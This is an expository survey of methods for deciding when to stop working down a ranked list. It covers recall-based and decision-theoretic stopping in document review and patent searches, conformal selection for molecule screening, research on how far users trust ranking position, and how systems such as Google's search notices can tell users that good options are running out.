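In a lawsuit or a medical review, people often have to find most of the relevant documents, so they set a target such as 90% recall. But nobody knows how many relevant documents there are. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) describes the main approaches. Most methods estimate the total, for example from a random sample of unread documents, as an elusion test does, or from a classifier's predictions about those documents. "Knee" methods instead look for the point where relevant documents suddenly become less frequent.

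Their own method, GRLStop, divides the ranked list into 100 equal batches. After each batch, a neural network decides whether to stop, based on the share of relevant documents in the batches already read and a classifier's predictions for the rest. The table shows its results with a target of 90%.

| Collection | Average recall | Topics that reached 90% | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews, 2017 | 93.5% | 77% | 6.5% |
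| Medical reviews, 2018 | 87.0% | 70% | 7.3% |
| Medical reviews, 2019 | 84.2% | 70% | 5.6% |
| A governor's emails | 95.0% | 94% | 1.0% |
| News articles | 91.6% | 64% | 1.8% |

People had to read only a small part of each collection, but average recall is a poor guide to the recall of any one review. In the news collection, average recall was above the target, yet more than a third of the topics fell below it.

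Users can make such misses rarer by reading more documents. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson trained versions of GRLStop, without the classifier, that gave different weights to recall and to the amount of reading. On the 2018 medical reviews, the balanced version reached 90% recall in 70% of cases, with 8% of the documents read. The version weighted toward recall did so in 83% of cases, with 16% read, and the version weighted toward less reading did so in 20% of cases, with under 3% read. The researchers argue that medical reviewers should put recall first, whereas lawyers may want to stop as close to the target as possible, to avoid extra cost and unnecessary disclosure.

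A recall target, such as finding 90% of all hits, makes little sense when hits are plentiful and interchangeable. The library docked against the D4 receptor contained an estimated 453,000 hits, far more than any laboratory wants to find.

### Stopping when more reading won't change the decision

Often people read documents to make a decision, and a few documents may settle it. Someone deciding whether to file a patent application needs only one piece of prior art, an earlier publication showing that the invention isn't new, to know that they shouldn't. Fletcher and Stevenson propose that a reader continue as long as

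ρ × EVPI > c.

Here ρ is the chance that the next document provides evidence that bears on the decision, and c is the cost of reading it. EVPI, the expected value of perfect information, is how much better the decision would be on average if the reader knew the truth. In the patent case, each irrelevant document lowers the reader's belief that prior art exists, and the drop is largest when the document had seemed likely to be relevant. A reader following the rule stops on finding prior art or when the search no longer seems worthwhile.

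Fletcher and Stevenson tested the rule on 1,000 simulated patent decisions, half of which had prior art to find. They set the cost of reading a document at a thousandth of the stakes, which are the sum of the gains from the two right decisions and the losses from the two wrong ones. The table shows results for a cautious applicant, who abandons the application only if prior art is at least 80% likely. Net value is the average payoff minus the cost of reading, as a share of the stakes.

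| Stopping rule | Documents read | Right decisions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-theoretic rule | 3.4 | 89.1% | 0.225 |
| Fixed number | 100 | 95.8% | 0.142 |
| Certified recall | 2,148 | 100% | −1.898 |

Lewis and colleagues' certified-recall rule did so badly largely because reading was so expensive. A perfect set of decisions was worth only 0.25 on average, so reading more than 250 documents could never pay. At £5 per document, the total stakes would be £5,000, which is low for a patent. If the stakes were £500,000 and each rule stopped where it did in the table, the net values would be about 0.228, 0.241 and 0.229, and the fixed number would do best. The decision-theoretic rule would stop later at that lower price relative to the stakes, but the lowest relative price Fletcher and Stevenson tested was ten times higher.

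The rule also undervalues reading in the patent case, because it counts the chance of prior art twice, in both ρ and EVPI. Suppose an applicant who plans to file thinks there is a 20% chance of prior art, and the next document has a 5% chance of revealing it if it exists. Then ρ is 1%. If avoiding a mistaken filing is worth 0.2, reading the document is worth 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, twice its cost of 0.001. But EVPI is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so an applicant following the rule would value the document at only 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 and stop.

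In medical reviews, one study is rarely enough to answer the question, and the results were closer. Fletcher and Stevenson tested their rules on 68 decisions about whether to adopt a diagnostic test. Their best version, which considers documents in batches, had the highest net value for cautious and balanced decision-makers. For those willing to act on weak evidence, simply reading 100 documents was better, with a net value of 0.236 compared with 0.196.

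### Stopping when the conclusion is settled

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes a rule that needs only a threshold, which avoids the difficulty of assigning a value to every right and wrong decision. Suppose doctors want to know whether a diagnostic test's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, is at least 75%. After each relevant study, a statistical model combines the results so far and gives a 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity. The reader stops once the whole interval is above or below 75%.

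They tried this on 135 questions from published reviews, and did the same for the false positive rate, with a threshold of 10%. They compared each conclusion with the one that all the studies together supported.

| Rule | Same conclusion, false positives | Documents left unread | Same conclusion, sensitivity | Documents left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the interval clears the threshold | 97.0% | 85.3% | 92.6% | 74.1% |
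| Stop at the "knee" | 99.3% | 74.7% | 98.1% | 74.7% |

For false positives, the new rule saved more reading than the knee method but led to a few more wrong conclusions. For sensitivity, the knee method saved more reading and led to fewer wrong conclusions. The new rule did better on questions that remain open even when all the studies are combined. For these questions, it kept the reader going to the end about 37% of the time for false positives and 53% for sensitivity, whereas the knee method almost always stopped early.

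Checking the interval after every study also makes it more likely to cross the threshold by chance, so the 95% figure is unreliable. The rule suits someone who wants a quick answer to a yes-or-no question, but not a reviewer who has to report all the evidence, because it found only 31% of the relevant studies for false positives and 42% for sensitivity.

### Choosing a whole batch in advance

All these rules let reviewers learn from each result before they continue, but a laboratory that orders its molecules in one batch has to choose the cut-off before it sees any results. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced a method for this, conformal selection, which limits the expected share of misses among the picks.

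Ordinary measures of confidence don't provide such a limit. Jin and Candès give an example with molecules tested against HIV, of which 3% were active. They had a model label the molecules, leaving some undecided, so that 90% of its labels allowed for the true result. About 80% of the molecules it labeled active were in fact inactive. The 90% was an average over all molecules, most of which were undecided, and the errors were concentrated among those labeled active. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% of the molecules labeled active were inactive.

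Conformal selection works as follows:

1. Choose the largest acceptable share of misses, q, such as 20%.
2. Collect n verified candidates that the model didn't train on, including both hits and misses. This is the calibration set.
3. For each of the m new candidates, count the misses in the calibration set that score higher. If there are x of them, the candidate's p-value is (1 + x) / (n + 1). A small p-value means that misses rarely score so high.
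4. Sort the new candidates by p-value and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk / m. Pick the first k candidates.

Suppose there are 999 calibration molecules and 1,000 new ones, and q is 20%. The laboratory can pick the 50 highest-scoring new molecules if at most 9 calibration misses score higher than the 50th. Because the two sets are almost the same size, the 50 picks should contain about as many misses. The formula adds 1 as a small safety margin, which makes 10 out of 50, or 20%.

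The method picks nothing if no k passes the test, which is likely when hits are rare or the calibration set is small. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so k must be at least m / (q(n + 1)). With a million new molecules and 999 calibration molecules, the laboratory would have to pick at least 5,000 molecules or none. To pick just 50, it would need about 100,000 verified molecules for calibration. A version that breaks ties at random can pick fewer, but its choices are partly random.

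### When the calibration set doesn't match

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means the calibration candidates and the new ones must be as alike as if someone had shuffled them together and split them at random. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested what happens when this fails. A model predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and a molecule counted as a hit if it dissolved readily enough to rank in the top fifth of the training data. All the new molecules had core structures that the model hadn't seen. The researchers calibrated the method first on molecules with familiar core structures, then on molecules with unfamiliar ones, and repeated the experiment 18 times.

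| Core structures in the calibration set | Target share of misses | Average share of misses | Runs with no picks | Average number of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% | 29.8% | 28% | 16.1 |
| | 20% | 30.3% | 6% | 44.8 |
| | 30% | 35.8% | 0% | 91.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 13.9% | 67% | 0.7 |
| | 20% | 16.5% | 33% | 15.9 |
| | 30% | 30.2% | 17% | 72.2 |

With familiar molecules, the share of misses exceeded every target. The model is more accurate on such molecules, so few misses in the calibration set had high scores, and the method underestimated the number of high-scoring misses among the new molecules. With matching molecules, the results were consistent with the targets. The 13.9% average is above its target of 10%, but with so few runs the true average could be anywhere from 0% to about 31%.

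The matching calibration set contained 428 molecules with unfamiliar structures, and a laboratory would have had to test all of them first. The method also didn't find better molecules. At the 20% target, 66.1% of its picks were hits, compared with 65.7% for the same number of molecules from the top of the model's ranking. Srivastava and Kassetty conclude that conformal selection provides a stopping rule but doesn't improve the ranking.

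A mismatch can also make the method too cautious. If the hypothetical laboratory calibrated the method on the 100 top-ranked molecules it has already tested, all 76 misses would score higher than every remaining molecule, so the method would pick nothing.

According to *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026), the guarantee still holds when the proportion of misses changes, if misses are at least as common in the calibration set as among the new candidates and their scores have the same distribution in both. If half of the calibration set are misses but nearly all the new candidates are, the method underestimates the number of misses by half, so a target of 20% misses among the selected candidates could produce about 40%.

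### What the guarantee leaves out

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) emphasizes that, even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the average over many possible runs and not to any single batch. Runs with no picks count as having no misses, which lowers the average. In the experiment by Srivastava and Kassetty, two thirds of the runs with matching molecules and a 10% target picked nothing. In the remaining third, about 42% of the picks were misses on average.

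The limit also applies to the whole batch, so it can hide poor candidates at the end, just as precision at k does. The invented laboratory's first 50 molecules contain 30 misses, so a limit of 60% would allow all of them, even though 70% of those in ranks 11 to 50 are misses. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* mentions a newer approach based instead on the chance that the last pick is a miss. This is closer to the basic rule, but the laboratory still has to decide what chance it can accept. If it breaks even at a 4% hit rate, it can accept a 96% chance that the last molecule will fail.

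## How should a system tell its user that good options are running out?

A stopping rule is useful only if the person working down the list knows the numbers it uses, and most ranked lists don't show them. These lists continue until the pool is empty, and a candidate's rank only shows how it compares with the others.

Even the top-ranked option can be poor. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) ranks vacancies by a job seeker's predicted chance of being hired. For the median job seeker, that chance is only 6% at the top vacancy. Someone whose best chance was 60% would get a list that looked the same.

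### How far do people trust position?

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) found that US college students strongly favored links near the top of Google's results, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. When the researchers made the results worse, the students looked more carefully but still did less well.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Each student did ten search tasks with Google's top ten results in their normal order, with the first two swapped, or in reverse order.

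| Order of results | Position of Google's top result | Its share of first clicks | Average time on the results page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | about 80% | 16.5 seconds |
| First two swapped | 2 | about 55% | 23.4 seconds |
| Reversed | 10 | about 50% | 37.6 seconds |

With the normal order, none of the students clicked on any of the last five results. When the same five results filled the top half of the page, each got up to 10% of the clicks. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Most of them studied library science or related subjects, so they may have been better at searching than most people.

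People may choose the top result because it takes less effort to reach or because they expect it to be better. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024) separated these reasons with paid experiments in which participants repeatedly chose products and paid to reveal a hidden attribute. Some participants knew that the order was random, so only effort could explain any preference for the top. The others didn't know how the products were ordered. Expectations explained a large part of the effect of position on choice.

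In a second experiment, the better products came first in the early rounds, and then the order secretly became random. Participants kept favoring products at the top of the list for several rounds. Someone whose first 50 candidates were good may similarly keep trusting a ranking that no longer helps. The experiments suggest that telling people how far to trust an order can change how they search, though no participants were warned that good products were running out.

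The evidence on AI recommendations is weaker. *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026), by the marketing agency Citation Labs, found that 74% of participants using Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with AI-written text, chose the top-ranked item. The study does not appear to have randomized the order, so the top item may often have been the best. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users of a platform for short-term work were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the 16th recommendation as a favorite than the first. The recommendations themselves also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

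AI shopping agents seem to depend less on a listing's position than human shoppers do. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings, and rank affected their choice of listings less. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list.

### A probability for each candidate, or a forecast for the batch

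The simplest signal is each candidate's estimated chance of being a hit. The estimates must be calibrated at the candidate's depth in the list, which is hard where hits are rare, and shown with enough decimals to tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.4% chance.

A forecast for the next batch is easier to plan with. The expected number of hits is the sum of the candidates' probabilities, so 50 candidates with a 4% chance each should give about 2 hits. The display should include a range because the number of hits will vary by chance. About 95% of such batches will have 0 to 4 hits, and 13% will have none.

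That range is too narrow if the probabilities might all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true hit rate is equally likely to be 7.5% or 0.5%. The forecast is still 2 hits, but the chance of finding none rises to 40%.

Users can also check a batch forecast against the results. A single failed test is little evidence against a stated chance of 20%. But if a system forecasts 10 hits in 50 tests and the laboratory finds 2 or fewer, that suggests the forecast was too high, because a result that low should occur only about once in 800 batches if the forecast is right. A search found no experiment that tested either display on people working down a list.

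### Groups that are too close to order

A numbered list implies that every candidate is better than the next. Lee and Ren (2026), in *Conformal ordering*, developed methods to identify which of those comparisons a user can rely on. One works as follows for 50 new candidates and a 10% limit on the chance of any error:

1. Take 450 verified candidates that the model didn't train on, and divide them into nine groups of 50.
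2. In each group, look at all the pairs that the model put in the wrong order, and find the widest gap between two predictions.
3. Take the widest of those nine gaps as the threshold.
4. Certify the order of two new candidates only if their predictions differ by more than the threshold.

The new batch is in effect a tenth group. If all ten are alike, there is at most a 1 in 10 chance that the new one contains the worst mistake, so all the certified pairs are in the right order at least 90% of the time.

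The system can then show groups instead of ranks. If the threshold is 2 and five candidates have predictions of 9.1, 9.0, 8.8, 6.0 and 5.9, the first three form one group and the last two another. It can also give each candidate a range of ranks. If two of 12 candidates are certainly better than a given one and two are certainly worse, that candidate ranks from 3rd to 10th.

This takes a lot of verified data. Lee and Ren prove that, with only 50 verified candidates for 50 new ones, any method with the same guarantee will fail to certify anything at least 40% of the time. Their less strict version limits the average share of wrong pairs among those certified. In tests on drug-protein binding strength data, it stayed within its limits with 200 verified candidates and up to 100 new ones. But groups based on this version lack the stricter version's guarantee.

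The method assumes that no two candidates are exactly equal, so it suits a measured quantity such as potency rather than a pass-or-fail result. As with conformal selection, the verified candidates must also resemble the new ones, so 450 molecules from the whole library would be the wrong comparison for 50 chosen by score. A group shows only that its members are hard to order, so a group of fifty candidates could be all excellent or all hopeless.

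### Hiring tools that show uncertainty

*Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for a hiring platform that shows recruiters how uncertain its ranking is. The prototype hides random parts of each applicant's profile, rescores what is left, and repeats this many times. It uses the resulting spread of scores to calculate the chance that the applicant holds each rank. Recruiters see applicants in order of average rank, and a second table lists those whose rank is most uncertain.

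The researchers assumed 1,000 applicants per job and a shortlist of 50. Once they took uncertainty into account, they could not distinguish between most applicants. For 16 jobs, the reported similarity scores imply that the ordinary shortlist and the new one shared between 0 and 41 names, with a median of 13.

That difference doesn't show which shortlist is better. Hiding parts of a profile measures how much the score depends on particular details, but a score can be consistent and still wrong. Average rank recovered the true order better than a single noisy score did in a simulation where the true ranks were known, but nobody knew the true order of the real applicants.

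Nair and colleagues discussed the prototype with 30 recruiters, other hiring specialists and policy makers in a half-day workshop. Participants liked the general idea, but one pointed out that a separate table of uncertain applicants could make the model's uncertainty look like the applicant's fault. Recruiters also have little time for detailed reviews. The workshop didn't measure whether the display led to better decisions.

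*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) proposes an interface that could ask for a missing fact, declare a tie or defer the decision instead of recommending anyone. This would distinguish applicants who are equally good from those about whom the system has too little information, which a ranked list doesn't do. The paper doesn't test the interface with users.

### When no option is acceptable

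A system can also draw a line on the list and recommend nothing below it. The line can mark the break-even point, which requires knowing the cost of a check and the value of a hit. It can also be set to limit the share of misses among the recommended candidates, as in conformal selection. A line can mislead users by suggesting that quality drops suddenly there, when the candidates just above and below it may be nearly the same.

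If every candidate falls below the cutoff, the system can report that it found no acceptable option. Ordinary reward models can't support such a message because they are trained on people's choices between two answers. Like many rerankers, they learn which answer is better but not whether either is good.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the people who compare answers an outside option, which is to reject both. Rejection has a fixed score of 0. The chance that someone chooses answer i is then

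e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two answers, and the 1 stands for rejection because e⁰ = 1. A score above 0 means that the answer is acceptable for that request.

People reject both of two answers about 4% of the time when the scores are 3 and 2, but 67% of the time when the scores are −1 and −2. An ordinary reward model would treat these cases alike, because the scores differ by 1 in both and the first answer would win 73% of direct comparisons.

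The cutoff score has to rise as the system writes more answers, because each one is another chance for a bad answer to score well by luck. Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that continued movie reviews. An answer was acceptable if a separate program judged its tone positive. When the system kept the highest-scoring of 32 answers instead of writing only one, the number of unacceptable answers that scored above 0 rose from 104 to 210, even though average quality improved.

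The stricter version writes 16 answers and accepts the best one if it scores above 0.60. Otherwise, it writes 16 more and requires a score above 0.75.

| Best answer | Best of 32, line at 0 | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, and accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, but accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable, but rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, and rejected | 177 | 336 |

The stricter version showed 147 fewer bad answers but withheld 474 more good ones. It is better only if showing a bad answer does more than about three times as much harm as withholding a good one.

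It would also make a poor warning. Of the 884 best answers it rejected, 62% were acceptable, so a message saying no answer was acceptable would be wrong more often than right. "No answer passed our check" would be accurate. The experiment used only simulated preferences, so it doesn't show how people would react to either message.

### Google's notices

Since April 2020, Google has shown a notice at the top of the page when a search finds no close match. It reads "it looks like there aren't any great matches for your search" and is followed by search tips. Google said at the launch that users can still go through the results. *After Testing; Google Launches Search Tips For Queries* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2020) reports that in earlier tests, users had to click a button to see them. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land that the notice would appear for a "fairly small proportion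 of queries" (*Google launches search tips for when the query doesn’t return great matches*).

Google's *Reliable results on Search* describes a similar notice for searches that find few signs of reliable information. Both notices describe the results as a whole and don't show where a list that starts well stops being useful.

For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million searches three times between October 2023 and September 2024. They took the search terms from social media posts that urged people to look something up, so the searches weren't typical. About 1% produced a warning, and at least 98% of the warnings were about poor matches.

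Google's warnings about unreliable results were rare and unstable. They appeared for 301 searches in the first round, and 154 of those had none five months later. When the researchers repeated the 301 searches every few hours, an average of 3.2% of the warnings disappeared from one run to the next, and changes in the results didn't explain the disappearances. A model the researchers trained to recognize unreliable results found 29 to 58 times as many cases as Google had marked.

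In August 2024 these warnings stopped appearing, though the average quality of the results had hardly changed. Many searches that used to trigger a warning still returned unreliable sites.

Robertson and colleagues didn't measure how the notices affected users. They cite earlier experiments in which warnings generally helped people judge low-quality or biased search results. In another experiment, warnings that a source's reputation was unknown slightly reduced trust in accurate sources.

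### Objections to warnings

People might ignore a warning. In the experiments with reordered results, participants noticed that something was wrong and still made worse choices, which gives this worry some support. But they had to work out the problem for themselves. A forecast shown next to the price when a laboratory is about to order its next 50 molecules would probably be harder to overlook than a general notice at the top of a page, though this needs testing.

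A badly calibrated warning may be worse than none. If a system warns too early that the good candidates are gone, its user misses hits and never finds out, because nobody tests the remaining candidates. A late warning is easier to notice because the user sees the extra candidates fail. The system should therefore show its past forecasts next to the actual results, and the user should occasionally test a few random candidates from below the cutoff.

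Any line will also leave some good candidates below it. In the tests against the D4 receptor, most of the estimated hits had scores far worse than those at which a chemist would normally stop. This argues strongly against deleting the rest of the list, but only weakly against marking the point where further tests cost more than they are expected to return. Google used to hide weak matches and now shows them under a notice, which is a sensible compromise. A line based only on the chance of a hit is also wrong if some hits are worth far more than others. A 1% chance of a hit worth $1 million justifies a $200 test, even if tests for ordinary hits need a 4% chance to break even.

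The hardest objection to answer is that a provider may not want its customers to stop. A company that charges for each search, test or generated answer earns more if they continue, and can encourage them with optimistic forecasts. A company that charges a flat fee but pays for the computing has an incentive to tell them too early that no good options are left.

Fong and colleagues tested a related conflict of interest by secretly moving the products worth least to the participant into the top two places. Participants gradually learned to adjust. The estimated loss to consumers was 0.84%, compared with 3.3% in a model without this learning. But these participants learned a product's value immediately and chose repeatedly, so a laboratory that gets one batch of results a month would learn much more slowly.

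Customers can protect themselves by saving each forecast before they see the results, or by having someone else make the forecasts. Paying for hits instead of tests would also help, provided that the customer decides what counts as a hit. Outside records are useful too. For example, Robertson and colleagues had been collecting Google's results pages themselves, so they noticed that its warnings about unreliable results had disappeared. They could find no public explanation.

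### A display for the laboratory

The hypothetical laboratory has tested its top 100 molecules and random samples from further down the list. It pays $200 per test and values a hit at $5,000, so a batch of 50 has to produce two hits to break even. Its display could show the following at two points on the list.

| | Before the first batch below rank 100 | Before the first batch below rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
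| Expected hits in the next 50 tests | About 3 | About 1 |
| Plausible range | 0 to 7 | 0 to 4 |
| Evidence | 12 hits in 200 random tests, ranks 101 to 1,000 | 4 hits in 200 random tests, ranks 1,001 to 10,000 |
| Cost of the batch | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected value of the hits | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Order within the batch | Not reliable enough to matter; buy the cheapest first | Not reliable enough to matter; buy the cheapest first |
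| Still untested in this range | 700 molecules, about 42 hits | 8,800 molecules, about 176 hits |
| Recommendation | Test this batch | Stop here, or retrain the model on the results so far and rank again |

The plausible ranges allow for both chance and the small number of earlier tests. The forecasts come from random tests, not from the model's scores, so they don't depend on the model's calibration. The entry about order assumes the laboratory has checked the order on verified molecules. Without such a check, the entry should read "unknown".

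The second-to-last row shows that a recommendation to stop doesn't mean the hits have run out. At rank 1,000, more hits lie ahead than in the whole previous range, but the display recommends stopping because each would take about 50 tests to find and the laboratory's limit is 25.

The forecasts are averages over wide ranges, so the change at rank 1,000 looks more sudden than it probably is. Molecules just past that point probably have a higher hit rate than the 2% average for ranks 1,001 to 10,000, and testing them might still break even. If the last few batches before rank 1,000 still contained two or three hits each, the chemists would have good reason to test one more batch and let the display update its forecast.
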